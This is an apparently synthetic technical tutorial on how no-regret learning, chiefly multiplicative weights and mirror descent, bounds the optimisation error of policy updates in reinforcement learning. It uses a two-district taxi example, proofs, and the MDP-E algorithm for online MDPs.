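# How no-regret learning bounds the optimisation error of policy updates in reinforcement learning

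## Policies, regret and the three kinds of error

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that studies sequences of decisions in which each action brings some reward and changes the situation for the next one. An algorithm usually starts with a poor decision rule, or policy, and improves it through repeated small updates. No-regret learning is an older theory, with roots in game theory and statistics, about repeated choices whose payoffs may change arbitrarily between rounds. It can be used to bound the gap between a policy and the best one after T updates. For a large family of algorithms, the part of this gap that comes from stopping after T updates is at most of order 1/√T.

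*On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues, 2019) shows with a small example that a policy's value is not a concave function of its action probabilities. The standard theorems of convex optimisation, which guarantee that climbing uphill leads to the highest point, therefore do not apply directly. For many policy-gradient methods, the folklore guarantee was only that they reach a stationary point, a policy at which the slope is zero and which may be far from the best. The regret argument avoids this difficulty by working in each state separately, where the quantity to maximise is linear in the action probabilities.

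### Markov decision processes

The usual model of sequential choice is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a reward r(s,a) for taking action a in state s, a probability P(s′|s,a) of moving to state s′, a distribution over starting states, and a discount factor 0 ≤ γ < 1. A reward t steps ahead counts γ^t times as much as a reward now. A policy π(a|s) gives the probability of each action in each state. Its return, J(π), is the expected discounted sum of rewards when the first state is drawn from the starting distribution, and its value V^π(s) is the same sum when the first state is s. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no value exceeds 1/(1−γ), which is 10 when γ = 0.9.

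A taxi driver works in two districts, the suburb and the centre. Each hour the driver either stays and works, or crosses to the other district and earns nothing. An hour's work pays 0.5 in the suburb and 1 in the centre. The day starts in the suburb, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. The best policy is to cross at once and then stay in the centre, for a return of 9. A driver who tosses a fair coin each hour to decide whether to stay or cross has an expected return of 3.625.

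The Q-function Q^π(s,a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following π from then on. The advantage is Q^π(s,a) minus V^π(s), which is the average of the Q-values under π in that state. For the coin-tossing driver they come to:

| State and action | Reward now | Q-value | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suburb, stay | 0.5 | 3.76 | +0.14 |
| Suburb, cross | 0 | 3.49 | −0.14 |
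| Centre, stay | 1 | 4.49 | +0.61 |
| Centre, cross | 0 | 3.26 | −0.61 |

Under the coin-tossing policy, staying in the suburb has a higher Q-value than crossing to the centre, even though the best policy crosses. A driver who will toss a coin again next hour gains too little from being in the centre to justify the trip. Q-values are defined relative to a particular policy and change when that policy changes.

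The discounted occupancy measure d^π(s) = (1−γ) Σ γ^t Pr(s_t = s) is the share of discounted time that policy π spends in state s, where the sum runs over all steps t and s_t is the state at step t. The factor 1−γ makes the shares add up to one. The coin-tossing driver spends 0.55 of discounted time in the suburb and 0.45 in the centre, while under the best policy the shares are 0.1 and 0.9. Multiplying each state's share by the policy's action probabilities in that state gives an occupancy measure over state-action pairs. The return is the average reward under that measure, divided by 1−γ.

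### The experts problem and regret

No-regret learning starts from a simpler situation with no states at all. In the experts problem, as Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, sets it out, a learner picks one of k actions in each round, collects that action's payoff, and then sees what every action would have paid. Today's choice has no effect on later payoffs. The learner may randomise, so write p_t(a) for the probability of action a in round t and g_t(a) for its gain. The regret after T rounds is

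Regret_T = max_a Σ_t g_t(a) − Σ_t Σ_a p_t(a) g_t(a),

the total gain of the best fixed action minus the learner's expected total. An algorithm is no-regret if this quantity grows more slowly than T whatever the gains, so that the average regret per round tends to zero or below. The comparator is whatever fixed action, or fixed distribution over actions, the learner's total stands against.

A fixed action can look like a modest standard when the gains are arbitrary. *Online Learning* (Orabona, 2019) motivates this standard with a guessing game. An opponent draws numbers independently from one distribution, and the player's loss on each guess is the squared error. Someone who knew the distribution would guess its mean every time, so the natural measure of a player's success is the excess loss over that single best guess. If the numbers can instead be arbitrary, the same measure becomes the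 excess loss over the best single guess in hindsight, and a player can still keep it small.

A learner cannot meet more ambitious standards, such as matching the best sequence of actions in hindsight. If a fair coin decides in each of T rounds which of two actions gives a reward of 1 and which gives 0, the best sequence earns T, while every learner has an expected total of T/2. The gap grows in proportion to T, however well the learner chooses. Chewi (2026), in *Lectures on Optimization*, also rules out a changing benchmark and measures progress against the best fixed point in hindsight. In the coin example, the best fixed action earns only slightly more than T/2, so a learner can approach it.

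The obvious strategy, "follow the leader", can fail to meet even this standard. It plays whichever action has the highest total gain so far. This is optimal when gains are independent draws from one distribution, but Hartline gives a two-action sequence in which the leader's gain is 0 in every round. Follow the leader then collects zero, while either action held fixed collects about T/2. Any deterministic rule has the same weakness, because an opponent who can predict the choice can assign it a gain of 0 and every other action a gain of 1. The remedy is to shift probability gradually towards actions that have done well. Multiplicative weights, also known as Hedge, multiplies each action's probability by exp(η × gain) and renormalises, where the step size η sets how strongly one round counts. For gains between 0 and h, Hartline bounds the average regret of a close variant by 2h√(ln k / T).

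The same update has a second description, which needs a measure of distance between distributions. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of p from q is

KL(p‖q) = Σ_x p(x) log(p(x)/q(x)).

The KL divergence of p from q is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise, and it is not symmetric. With natural logarithms, the divergence of (0.9, 0.1) from (0.5, 0.5) is 0.37, while in the other direction it is 0.51. It is infinite when p gives some probability to an outcome that q excludes. Multiplicative weights picks the distribution that maximises the expected latest gain minus a penalty of 1/η times the KL divergence from the current distribution. A small η therefore means a heavy penalty and a short step. No distribution over k actions has a divergence from the uniform distribution above log k. This is why the regret bound depends on the number of actions only through log k,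 which doubles when k goes from a thousand to a million.

### Q-values as gains

In an MDP, unlike in an experts problem, actions affect future rewards. For example, crossing to the centre changes what the driver can earn next. Q-values account for this by summarising an action's future consequences in a single number. At update t, the algorithm evaluates its policy π_t. It then treats each state as a separate experts problem, with the actions as experts and their current Q-values in that state as the gains. Advantages work equally well, because subtracting the same number from every gain in a state scales all the weights by the same factor, which cancels when the weights are renormalised.

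For the coin-tossing driver, one such update with η = 1 raises the probability of staying from 0.5 to 0.57 in the suburb and to 0.77 in the centre. The policy in the suburb has moved in the wrong direction, but the return still rises from 3.625 to 5.58 because the driver now makes better use of the centre. That change in the centre also reverses the order of the suburb's Q-values, so that crossing is now worth 5.66 and staying 5.52. Such changes in a state's gains can look arbitrary from within that state, and no-regret algorithms can handle arbitrary gains.

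Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, explain why a no-regret algorithm is needed. Ideally, each policy would put all its weight on the actions that score highest in its own evaluation, but the evaluation takes the policy as input, so the policy must be chosen first. A regret bound requires only that the whole sequence of policies do nearly as well, in total, as one fixed comparator.

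Small regret in every state implies a small gap in return, by the performance difference lemma. The gap between a comparator policy π* and π_t equals 1/(1−γ) times the advantage, under π_t, of the actions π* would take, averaged over the states that π* visits. In the taxi example, this is 10 × (0.1 × (−0.1375) + 0.9 × 0.6125) = 5.375, the difference between 9 and 3.625. The weights 0.1 and 0.9 come from the states π* visits, so they stay the same at every update. The sum of the gaps over T updates is therefore a weighted sum of the regrets in each state, with constant weights. If the average regret in every state is of order 1/√T, so is the average value gap. Jiang and Xie give the rate as √(log|A|/K), where |A| is the number of actions and K is the number of updates, written T here.

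That conclusion applies to the average return of the policies π_1 to π_T. A mixture policy that draws one of them at random at the start of each episode and follows it throughout has exactly this average return. A guarantee for the last iterate, π_T, requires a further argument.

Two common doubts about regret are much weaker in this setting. An MDP gives the learner a fixed target even when gains change, since one policy is optimal from every starting state. Orabona grants that for arbitrary sequences it is unclear whether a single fixed comparator is worth competing with. Regret also remains useful when gains react to the learner, as Q-values do, because it scores the comparator's actions by the Q-values that actually arose, which is the quantity in the performance difference lemma. *Experts with Lower-Bounded Loss Feedback* (2020) repeats a common observation that regret is a much clearer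 benchmark when the opponent fixes the gains in advance. If the gains react, the comparator's total is no longer what it would have earned by playing from the start, but the lemma doesn't use that hypothetical total.

The guarantee can still be very loose. With two actions and Q-values of at most 10, Hartline's bound puts the average regret after 10,000 updates below 0.17, and multiplying by 1/(1−γ) gives a value gap of up to 1.7. The taxi driver, with exact Q-values and η = 1, is within 1.4 of the best return after two updates and within 0.4 after three. The bound has to cover the worst sequence of gains, and the exact Q-values of a slowly changing policy are far from that worst case.

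### What more updates cannot repair

Increasing T reduces only the optimisation error, the part of a learned policy's shortfall that comes from making finitely many updates. Estimation error comes from limited data. A driver who has logged six hours in the centre may have a poor estimate of what an hour there pays, and updates based on the wrong figure will lead to the wrong policy. Approximation error arises when the class of policies or value functions is too small to include a good one. Suppose the driver's policy must use the same probability of staying in both districts. The best such policy stays with probability about 0.92 and has a return of about 5.96, which is about 3 below the unrestricted optimum, and neither more updates nor more data can close that gap.

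Agarwal and colleagues separate the three errors explicitly for the natural policy gradient, which amounts to multiplicative weights on the advantages when the policy has a separate softmax parameter for every state and action. For two actions and up to constants, their bound on the value gap is 1/((1−γ)√T) plus a term that does not depend on T. The second term contains a statistical error, ε_stat, and an approximation error, ε_approx, each multiplied by a factor for how well the data represent what an optimal policy would encounter. With N samples, ε_stat falls like 1/√N, but the bound depends on its square root, so its contribution falls only like N^(−1/4), and reducing that contribution tenfold takes ten thousand times as much data. ε_approx is zero when the features can represent every policy's values exactly. Once the first term is smaller than the second, further updates reduce the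 bound very little.

### Comparing rates

Rates usually appear in big-O notation. An error is O(1/√T) if it is at most C/√T for some constant C that does not depend on T. Three rates recur in the analysis of policy updates: 1/√T, 1/T, and geometric decay, in which every update multiplies the error by a constant factor below one. The table uses C = 1 and a factor of 0.9.

| Error after T updates | Updates to reach 0.1 | To reach 0.01 | To reach 0.001 | Cost of cutting the error by ten |
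|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/√T | 100 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 | 100 times as many |
| 1/T | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10 times as many |
| 0.9^T | 22 | 44 | 66 | about 22 more |

Optimisation texts often give the number of updates needed to reach an error ε, which is of order 1/ε², 1/ε or log(1/ε), instead of the error after a given number of updates. Chewi shows that gradient descent on a smooth convex function brings the error in function value down to ε within order 1/ε updates. If the function is also strongly convex, meaning that its curvature has a positive lower limit, the count falls to order log(1/ε).

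In a large problem, an algorithm whose optimisation error shrinks more slowly in T can have the more useful guarantee. Among the methods that Agarwal and colleagues compare, approximate value iteration and policy iteration have an optimisation term that shrinks like γ^T, much faster than the 1/√T of the natural policy gradient. But the bounds for the first two methods also include the largest error in the estimated values over all states and actions, while the bound for the natural policy gradient depends on errors averaged over a distribution. Regression on sampled data typically controls the average error but does little to bound the largest one.

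Work in online learning commonly shows only how a bound depends on T and treats everything else as constant. Jiang and Xie warn that this can be inappropriate in reinforcement learning, where a hidden factor may be exponential in the number of steps. The regret argument has no exponential factor, but it does have two factors of 1/(1−γ), one from the performance difference lemma and one from the range of the Q-values. Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies their product by a hundred, so at a rate of 1/√T, guaranteeing the same gap takes ten thousand times as many updates.

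## The multiplicative-weights bound and its proof

The 1/√T rate for average regret comes from one inequality about the experts problem, and its proof takes only a few lines. Suppose there are A actions, and that in every round all their gains lie between 0 and M. The gains will later be Q-values, so q_t(a) now stands for the gain of action a in round t. Let p_1 be the learner's starting distribution and u any fixed comparator distribution. With step size η, multiplicative weights satisfies

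Regret_T(u) = Σ_t Σ_a (u(a) − p_t(a)) q_t(a) ≤ KL(u‖p_1)/η + ηTM²/8.

Putting all of u's weight on the best action in hindsight gives the regret defined earlier. The first term of the bound, KL(u‖p_1)/η, is called the distance term because it depends on how far the learner starts from the comparator. The second, ηTM²/8, is the step term, which grows with the step size η and the number of rounds T.

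### The update as a mirror-descent step

After seeing the gains of round t, the learner chooses the distribution p that maximises

Σ_a p(a) q_t(a) − (1/η) KL(p‖p_t).

To find the maximiser, let Z_t = Σ_a p_t(a) exp(ηq_t(a)) and define

p_{t+1}(a) = p_t(a) exp(ηq_t(a)) / Z_t.

Taking logarithms of this definition and averaging over a under an arbitrary distribution p gives an identity:

Σ_a p(a) q_t(a) − (1/η) KL(p‖p_t) = (1/η) ln Z_t − (1/η) KL(p‖p_{t+1}).

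Only the last divergence on the right-hand side depends on p. It is zero when p = p_{t+1} and positive otherwise, so p_{t+1} is the unique maximiser. This is the multiplicative-weights update, with Z_t as the normalising constant.

If two actions have probability 0.5 each, gains of 1 and 0, and η = 1, the update moves the probabilities to 0.73 and 0.27. The expected latest gain is 0.73 and the penalty is 0.11, for a net value of 0.62. Keeping both probabilities at 0.5 would give a net value of 0.5, and moving all the way to the better action would give 1 − ln 2, or about 0.31.

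Applying the update repeatedly multiplies the exponentials together, so that

p_{t+1}(a) ∝ p_1(a) exp(η Σ_{s≤t} q_s(a)).

The current distribution so depends on the past only through each action's total gain. An action that starts with positive probability always keeps some, and one that starts at zero stays at zero. As η tends to infinity, the learner's weight concentrates on the action with the highest total gain so far. De Rooij, van Erven and colleagues (2013), in *Follow the Leader If You Can, Hedge If You Must*, therefore treat Hedge as a generalisation of follow the leader.

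### One update with several names

Researchers in several fields arrived at this update separately, as Orabona recounts. The experts problem goes back to Vovk in 1990 and to Littlestone and Warmuth, who published their journal paper in 1994. In Littlestone and Warmuth's weighted majority algorithm, experts predict a yes-or-no outcome, the learner chooses the prediction with more total weight behind it, and every expert who was wrong loses a constant fraction of its weight. Hedge, which Freund and Schapire published in 1995 and 1997, extends the idea to losses of any size within a known range. Fudenberg and Levine independently found the weighted majority rule in game theory, also in 1995.

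Kivinen and Warmuth's exponentiated gradient, from 1997, applies the same formula to convex losses. The "gain" of each coordinate is minus the loss function's slope in that direction at the current point. A convex function lies above its tangents, so the regret on the losses is at most the regret on these linear gains, and the same bound holds.

Nemirovski and Yudin introduced mirror descent in 1983 to minimise a single fixed function. Beck and Teboulle rewrote it in 2003 in terms of a divergence penalty and rediscovered exponentiated gradient as a special case. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi made the same connection for the online setting in their 2006 textbook. Multiplicative weights, Hedge and exponentiated gradient are thus all online mirror descent with a KL penalty.

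### The proof

The proof follows the divergence of the comparator from the learner's current distribution, KL(u‖p_t). Setting p = u in the identity above and rearranging gives the exact change in one round:

KL(u‖p_t) − KL(u‖p_{t+1}) = η Σ_a u(a) q_t(a) − ln Z_t.

The comparator's gain already appears on the right, while the learner's gain is hidden inside ln Z_t. Hoeffding's lemma brings it out. If a random variable X takes values in an interval of length M, then

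ln E[exp(ηX)] ≤ η E[X] + η²M²/8.

The proof treats the left-hand side as a function of η, which is zero at η = 0 and has slope E[X] there. Its second derivative is the variance of X under a reweighted distribution on the same interval. A variable confined to an interval of length M has variance at most M²/4, reached when half the probability is at each end. Integrating this bound twice gives η²M²/8.

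Z_t is the average of exp(ηq_t(a)) when the learner draws a from p_t, so the lemma gives ln Z_t ≤ η Σ_a p_t(a) q_t(a) + η²M²/8. Substituting this into the one-round change yields

η Σ_a (u(a) − p_t(a)) q_t(a) ≤ KL(u‖p_t) − KL(u‖p_{t+1}) + η²M²/8.

So whenever the comparator beats the learner by more than ηM²/8 in a round, the learner moves closer to the comparator. The divergence can fall by at most KL(u‖p_1) overall, because it starts at that value and can't be negative. When we sum over the rounds, the intermediate divergences cancel, leaving KL(u‖p_1) − KL(u‖p_{T+1}), which is at most KL(u‖p_1). Dividing by η completes the proof.

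The proof makes no assumption about how the gains are generated, so it also covers gains that depend on the learner's policy, as Q-values do. It uses the values of the gains only through their spread within each round, so the same M applies to advantages, even though some are negative.

For losses in [0,1], De Rooij and colleagues do the same calculation by comparing the learner's loss in each round with a "mix loss", which is −(1/η) times the logarithm of the average of exp(−η × loss). The total mix loss over all rounds exceeds the best expert's total loss by at most (ln K)/η, where K is the number of experts. The learner's loss exceeds the mix loss by at most η/8 per round. They call this excess the mixability gap, and it is useful later because a learner can observe it.

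### Choosing the step size

A larger η shrinks the distance term and inflates the step term. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, which happens at

η = (1/M) √(8 KL(u‖p_1)/T), where the bound becomes M √(T · KL(u‖p_1)/2).

If p_1 is uniform, KL(u‖p_1) is at most ln A, with equality when u puts all its probability on a single action. Setting η = (1/M)√(8 ln A/T) therefore gives regret of at most M√(T ln A/2) against every comparator, and average regret of at most M√(ln A/(2T)).

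With four actions and M = 1, an average regret of 0.01 takes about 6,930 rounds. Gains with ten times the range require a hundred times as many rounds for the same absolute accuracy. The constant in this bound is smaller than the one from Chewi's general theorem below, unless the gains are centred first, and 2√2 times smaller than the one in Hartline's bound. For the taxi driver, with Q-values of at most 10, this bound lowers the guaranteed value gap after 10,000 updates from 1.7 to about 0.59.

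The starting distribution does not have to be uniform. If the comparator is a single action a, then KL(u‖p_1) = ln(1/p_1(a)). A starting probability of 0.5 on the best action gives a divergence of 0.69, and 0.001 gives 6.9, the same as for a uniform start over a thousand actions. If the starting probability is zero, the divergence is infinite and the bound gives no guarantee.

Starting from a p_1 close to the comparator u helps fully only if η is tuned to KL(u‖p_1), which the learner doesn't know in advance. Orabona points out that no single η achieves a regret of order √(T · KL(u‖p_1)) for every u. Some other algorithms do, but they work on quite different principles.

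### What each term costs

Suppose the learner starts from the uniform distribution over two actions, with M = 1 and T = 100. The tuned step size is η = √(8 ln 2/100) ≈ 0.235. The distance term ln 2/η and the step term ηT/8 are then both about 2.94, so their sum, the bound, is about 5.9.

Suppose first that the gains are (1,0) in every round, so the best action gains 100 in total. In round t the learner puts probability 1/(1 + e^{η(t−1)}) on the second action. These probabilities add up to about 3.2 over the 100 rounds, which is the expected gain the learner loses by starting away from the best action and approaching it in small steps. The corresponding integral is exactly ln 2/η.

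Now suppose the gains alternate between (1,0) and (0,1), so that either action gains 50 in total. In each odd round the learner gives both actions equal probability and gains 0.5. It then raises the probability of the action that just gained to 0.559, but the other action gains next, so the learner gets only 0.441. Over 50 such rounds, the loss of 0.059 adds up to about 2.9, close to ηT/8. The learner's starting distribution was as good as any other, and it lost only because it reacted to gains that then reversed.

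The table gives the regret on both sequences for three step sizes.

| Step size η | Gains always (1,0) | Gains alternating | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 14.0 | 0.6 | 14.5 |
| 0.235 | 3.2 | 2.9 | 5.9 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 11.6 | 13.2 |

An opponent can cause both kinds of regret in a single run. After 80 rounds of alternating gains, the learner's probabilities are even again, so the next 20 rounds, all (1,0), add almost as much regret as a full constant sequence would. The total regret is 5.5, close to the bound of 5.9.

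Gravin, Peres and Sivan (2016), in *Tight Lower Bounds for Multiplicative Weights Algorithmic Families*, call the two patterns "looping" and "straight-line". Their opponent uses the looping pattern for most of the game and the straight-line pattern for the last T^{3/4} rounds. For an even number of actions, the regret of multiplicative weights under the best choice of η then approaches √(T ln A/2), which is the upper bound. The analysis is therefore tight for this algorithm, even with only two actions. Letting η decrease over time does not lower this limit. If η may vary arbitrarily from round to round, or be random, the worst-case regret is still at least two thirds as large.

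Tuning the step size for the worst case can make regret unnecessarily large when the gains are easy. *On the optimality of the Hedge algorithm in the stochastic regime* (2018) considers losses that never change, with one expert always right and all the others always wrong. Hedge with a constant, tuned step size still has regret of order √T, because a longer horizon requires a smaller η, which slows the approach to the best expert. In the two-action example with constant gains, a learner with η = 1 has total regret below 1 over any number of rounds, while the learner tuned for 10,000 rounds has regret of about 30. Similarly, natural policy gradient with exact values can use larger steps and converge faster than 1/√T because its gains do not change adversarially.

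### No algorithm has a better rate

The earlier coin-toss example with two actions, in which every learner's expected total is T/2, also gives a lower bound on regret. If S is the number of heads minus the number of tails, the better action collects T/2 + |S|/2. For large T, the expected value of |S| is about √(2T/π), so the expected regret is about √(T/(2π)), or 4.0 when T = 100.

For each learner, there is at least one sequence of gains on which its expected regret is at least as large as its average over random sequences, because an average can't exceed every value being averaged. The argument does not construct this sequence, but it applies to every algorithm.

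Suppose each of A actions receives a reward of 0 or 1 in every round, decided by a separate fair coin toss. Each action's total reward over T rounds has mean T/2 and standard deviation √T/2. For large A and T, the largest total exceeds the mean by about √(2 ln A) standard deviations, or √(T ln A/2). This matches the upper bound for multiplicative weights, including the constant. Orabona credits this result to Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues in the 1990s.

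With few actions, the constant can be improved somewhat. Cover showed in 1965 that the best possible regret for two actions approaches √(T/(2π)) ≈ 0.40√T, and gave an algorithm that attains it. The worst-case regret of tuned multiplicative weights is 0.59√T, about 50% higher.

The Q-values of a slowly changing policy are more predictable than coin tosses, where past results contain no information about the next one. One way to exploit this predictability is to use optimistic updates, which include a guess at the next gains.

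### Other divergences

KL is one member of a family of penalties called Bregman divergences. Given a smooth, strictly convex function φ, the Bregman divergence is

D_φ(x,y) = φ(x) − φ(y) − ⟨∇φ(y), x − y⟩,

where ⟨·,·⟩ is the sum of products of corresponding entries. It is the height of φ at x above the tangent plane that touches φ at y. Choosing φ(p) = Σ_a p(a) ln p(a), the negative entropy, gives the KL divergence between distributions. Choosing half the sum of squares gives half the squared Euclidean distance.

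Online mirror descent chooses the p_{t+1} that maximises ⟨q_t, p⟩ − (1/η) D_φ(p, p_t) over the allowed set. Without constraints, the solution satisfies ∇φ(p_{t+1}) = ∇φ(p_t) + ηq_t. The learner maps its point through ∇φ into a "mirror" space, which gives the method its name, adds the gains scaled by η, and maps the result back. When φ is the negative entropy, ∇φ is a logarithm plus a constant, so this addition multiplies the probability of each action a by exp(ηq_t(a)). Renormalising then makes the probabilities sum to one.

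Chewi proves the general regret bound

Regret_T(u) ≤ D_φ(u, p_1)/η + ηTL²/(2α).

Here α measures how strongly φ curves, in the sense that D_φ(x,y) ≥ (α/2)‖x − y‖² for some chosen norm and all x and y. L is the largest dual norm of any gain vector. For KL, Pinsker's inequality gives α = 1 when the distance between two distributions is the sum of the absolute differences of their entries. The dual norm of a gain vector is then its largest absolute entry. Subtracting M/2 from every gain leaves the update unchanged and makes L equal to M/2, so the general theorem gives the step term ηTM²/8 without Hoeffding's lemma.

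The Euclidean version adds ηq_t to the probabilities and projects the result back onto the set of distributions. A uniform start is never more than ½ away from the comparator in half-squared distance, which is a better figure than ln A. The trouble is the size of the gains. In the Euclidean norm, a vector of A entries between −M/2 and M/2 can have length M√A/2, and after tuning η the regret bound is (M/2)√(AT). The dependence on the number of actions is thus √A, against √(ln A) for KL. For M = 1, these bounds guarantee an average regret of 0.01 after the following numbers of rounds:

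| Actions | KL penalty | Euclidean penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3,470 | 5,000 |
| 4 | 6,930 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 34,500 | 2.5 million |
| 1,000,000 | 69,100 | 2.5 billion |

The comparison depends on the gains. If only one action has a non-zero gain in each round, the Euclidean length of the gain vector no longer grows with A, and the Euclidean bound becomes M√T. This is lower than the KL bound when there are eight or more actions. Orabona states that, in general, the KL bound is between √(ln A/A) and √(ln A) times the Euclidean bound, up to constants. Q-values are usually non-zero for most actions at once, which favours KL.

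A Euclidean step can set a probability to exactly zero and restore it later, while a KL step can do neither. The KL update is simpler because the Euclidean projection has no closed form. A computer can still find the projection in time of order A ln A. All these bounds assume that the learner solves each maximisation exactly. A neural-network policy usually can't, so the bounds need an extra term for the resulting error.

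### When the number of rounds is unknown

The tuned η depends on T. In reinforcement learning the designer often fixes the number of updates beforehand, so a constant η is enough. Otherwise the simplest remedy is the doubling trick. *From Many Models, One* (2025), a paper on macroeconomic forecasting, divides time into phases of length 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and restarts Hedge in each phase with the step size tuned to that phase's length. The phases' regret bounds form a geometric series that sums to at most √(T ln A)/(√2 − 1). This bound grows at the same rate as when T is known, but its constant is about 3.4 times as large.

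Each restart throws away what the learner has found out about the actions. *Optimal Posterior Sampling for Policy Identification in Tabular Markov Decision Processes* (2026) gives this as the reason for using a step size that decreases over time instead. A suitable form is

p_t(a) ∝ exp(η_t Σ_{s<t} q_s(a)),

with η_t proportional to 1/√t. This is an instance of follow-the-regularised-leader, which in each round maximises the total past gain minus a penalty of 1/η_t times the divergence from the uniform distribution. From Orabona's analysis, centred gains and η_t = (2/M)√(ln A/t) give a regret of at most M√(T ln A), only √2 times the bound for known T. The same kind of schedule also does well on easy problems. With η_t = √(8 ln A/t), *On Optimal Robustness to Adversarial Corruption in Online Decision Problems* (2021) proves a regret of order ln A/Δ, which does not grow with T, when one action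 is better than all the others by an average margin Δ.

Multiplying the whole sum of past gains by η_t matters when η_t decreases over time. The mirror-descent update p_{t+1}(a) ∝ p_t(a) exp(η_t q_t(a)) applies η_t only to the latest gain. It produces the same distributions when η is constant, but its regret can grow in proportion to T when η_t decreases. *Best-Case Lower Bounds in Online Learning* (2021) cites the linear-regret result from earlier work by Orabona and Pál.

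Two actions are enough to show the failure. Let η_t = √(8 ln 2/t), and let the gains be (1,0) for 100 rounds and (0,1) for the next 270. The large early steps push the probability of the second action down to about e^(−44), and the later steps are so much smaller that this probability is still slightly below 1/2 at the end. The learner earns about 104 in total, while always playing the second action would earn 270. The follow-the-regularised-leader version weights early and late gains equally, so it switches to the second action soon after round 200 and earns about 268.

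The proof fails at the corresponding step because dividing each round's inequality by its own η_t prevents the divergences from cancelling. The remaining terms depend on the largest KL(u‖p_t) during the run, which has no upper bound. A Euclidean penalty avoids the problem because the Euclidean distance between any two distributions is bounded.

The equivalence of the two rules under a constant η also depends on the method staying away from the boundary, as KL steps from a uniform start do. Soleymani, Farina and Jaillet (2026), in *Exact-Form Regret for Gradient Descent, Mirror Descent and Follow-the-Regularized-Leader*, study comparators that may change with the learner's current point and construct one against which mirror descent has regret of order √T but follow-the-regularised-leader has regret proportional to T. The performance difference lemma needs only a fixed comparator in each state,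 so this distinction does not affect the bounds on policy updates.

A learner can also set η from what it observes. The step term ηT/8 is an upper bound on the accumulated mixability gap, which may be much smaller. AdaHedge (de Rooij et al.) sets η_t to ln A divided by the gap accumulated so far. On alternating gains, the gap keeps growing and η_t falls, which preserves a worst-case regret of order √T. On constant gains, the gap soon almost stops growing, so η_t stays large and the learner quickly settles on the better action.

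## Online Markov decision processes: an experts algorithm in every state

Even-Dar, Kakade and Mansour extended the experts bound to sequential decisions in *Experts in a Markov Decision Process* (2004) and gave a fuller account in *Online Markov Decision Processes* (2009). The transition probabilities are fixed and the learner knows them, but an adversary may choose a new reward function r_t at every time step, which makes the problem harder than finding the best policy in a fixed MDP. After acting, the learner sees all of r_t, including the rewards for states it did not visit and actions it did not take. Their example is a long road trip on which the roads stay the same, the traffic keeps changing, and the radio reports conditions everywhere.

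Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and there is no discounting. The regret is the expected total reward of the best fixed policy over T steps, chosen in hindsight, minus the learner's expected total reward. The adversary can't react to the learner's actual path. Otherwise it could set the reward to 0 in whatever state the learner occupied. The learner updates its policy at every time step, so T counts both steps and updates.

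Even the best fixed policy may do badly when rewards keep changing. *Near-Optimal Dynamic Regret for Adversarial Linear Mixture MDPs* (2024) therefore compares the learner with a policy that can also change over time.

### One expert per policy

The obvious approach is to treat every deterministic policy as an expert. Even-Dar and colleagues first study this in an idealised setting, where a learner who picks policy π at step t immediately receives ρ_t(π), the long-run average reward of π under r_t. The current state then has no effect on the learner's reward, so the task is an ordinary experts problem.

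With S states and A actions there are A^S deterministic policies. The logarithm of that number is S ln A, so the average regret is at most √(S ln A/T), a bound that grows with the number of states. Computation is a worse obstacle, because the algorithm needs a weight for each policy, and a five-by-five grid with four moves per square has 4^25 policies, about 10^15. Outside the idealised setting, a further problem is that the reward at step t depends on the current state, and therefore on what earlier policies did.

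Follow-the-perturbed-leader avoids enumerating the policies. It adds random noise to the summed past rewards, then finds the best policy for these perturbed rewards in polynomial time. Its regret bound in the idealised setting is √(SA/T), which still grows with the number of states.

### The MDP-E algorithm

MDP-E, short for "MDP Expert", places a separate experts algorithm in each state, with that state's actions as the experts. Each time step has four parts:

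1. Read the distribution π_t(·|s) from the experts algorithm in every state s. Together these distributions form the policy π_t.
2. Draw an action from π_t in the current state, and observe r_t.
3. Compute the Q-function Q_t of the policy π_t under the rewards r_t.
4. Give each state's algorithm the gains Q_t(s,·), and let it update.

If the experts algorithm is multiplicative weights, the update is π_{t+1}(a|s) ∝ π_t(a|s) exp(ηQ_t(s,a)). The grid now needs 100 weights instead of 10^15. The learner updates the policy in every state at every step, even in states far from its own, because it can compute Q_t everywhere from the known transition probabilities and the full reward function.

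Without discounting, an infinite sum of rewards would usually diverge, so the Q-function measures rewards relative to the policy's average:

Q_t(s,a) = E[ Σ_k (r_t(s_k,a_k) − ρ_t(π_t)) ],

where the path starts with action a in state s and then follows π_t. The calculation holds r_t fixed, as if the current rewards would last for ever.

This sum converges if the starting state's influence fades quickly. Even-Dar and colleagues assume a mixing time τ ≥ 1 such that, under any policy, one step multiplies the difference between any two state distributions by at most e^(−1/τ). They measure the difference by summing the absolute differences in probability over all states. The taxi problem violates this assumption, because a driver who always stays never leaves the starting district. Suppose instead that each hour, with probability 0.2, a passenger takes the driver to a district decided by a coin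 toss, whatever the driver intended. Each hour then multiplies the difference by at most 0.8, so τ = 1/ln(1/0.8), or about 4.5 hours.

### The performance difference lemma

The lemma explains why Q-values are the right gains. For any two policies π and π′ and a reward function r, write ρ for the average reward, d^{π′} for the long-run state distribution of π′, and V^π(s) for the average of Q^π(s,a) over the actions of π. Then

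ρ(π′) − ρ(π) = Σ_s d^{π′}(s) Σ_a π′(a|s) (Q^π(s,a) − V^π(s)).

The proof starts from the recurrence that Q-values satisfy:

Q^π(s,a) = r(s,a) − ρ(π) + Σ_{s′} P(s′|s,a) V^π(s′).

We average both sides over s drawn from d^{π′} and a drawn from π′(·|s). The reward term becomes ρ(π′). The next state s′ also has distribution d^{π′}, because following π′ leaves its long-run distribution unchanged, so the last term becomes the average of V^π under d^{π′}. Moving that term to the left-hand side gives the lemma.

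With discounting, the occupancy measure takes the place of the long-run distribution:

J(π′) − J(π) = (1/(1−γ)) Σ_s d^{π′}(s) Σ_a π′(a|s) (Q^π(s,a) − V^π(s)).

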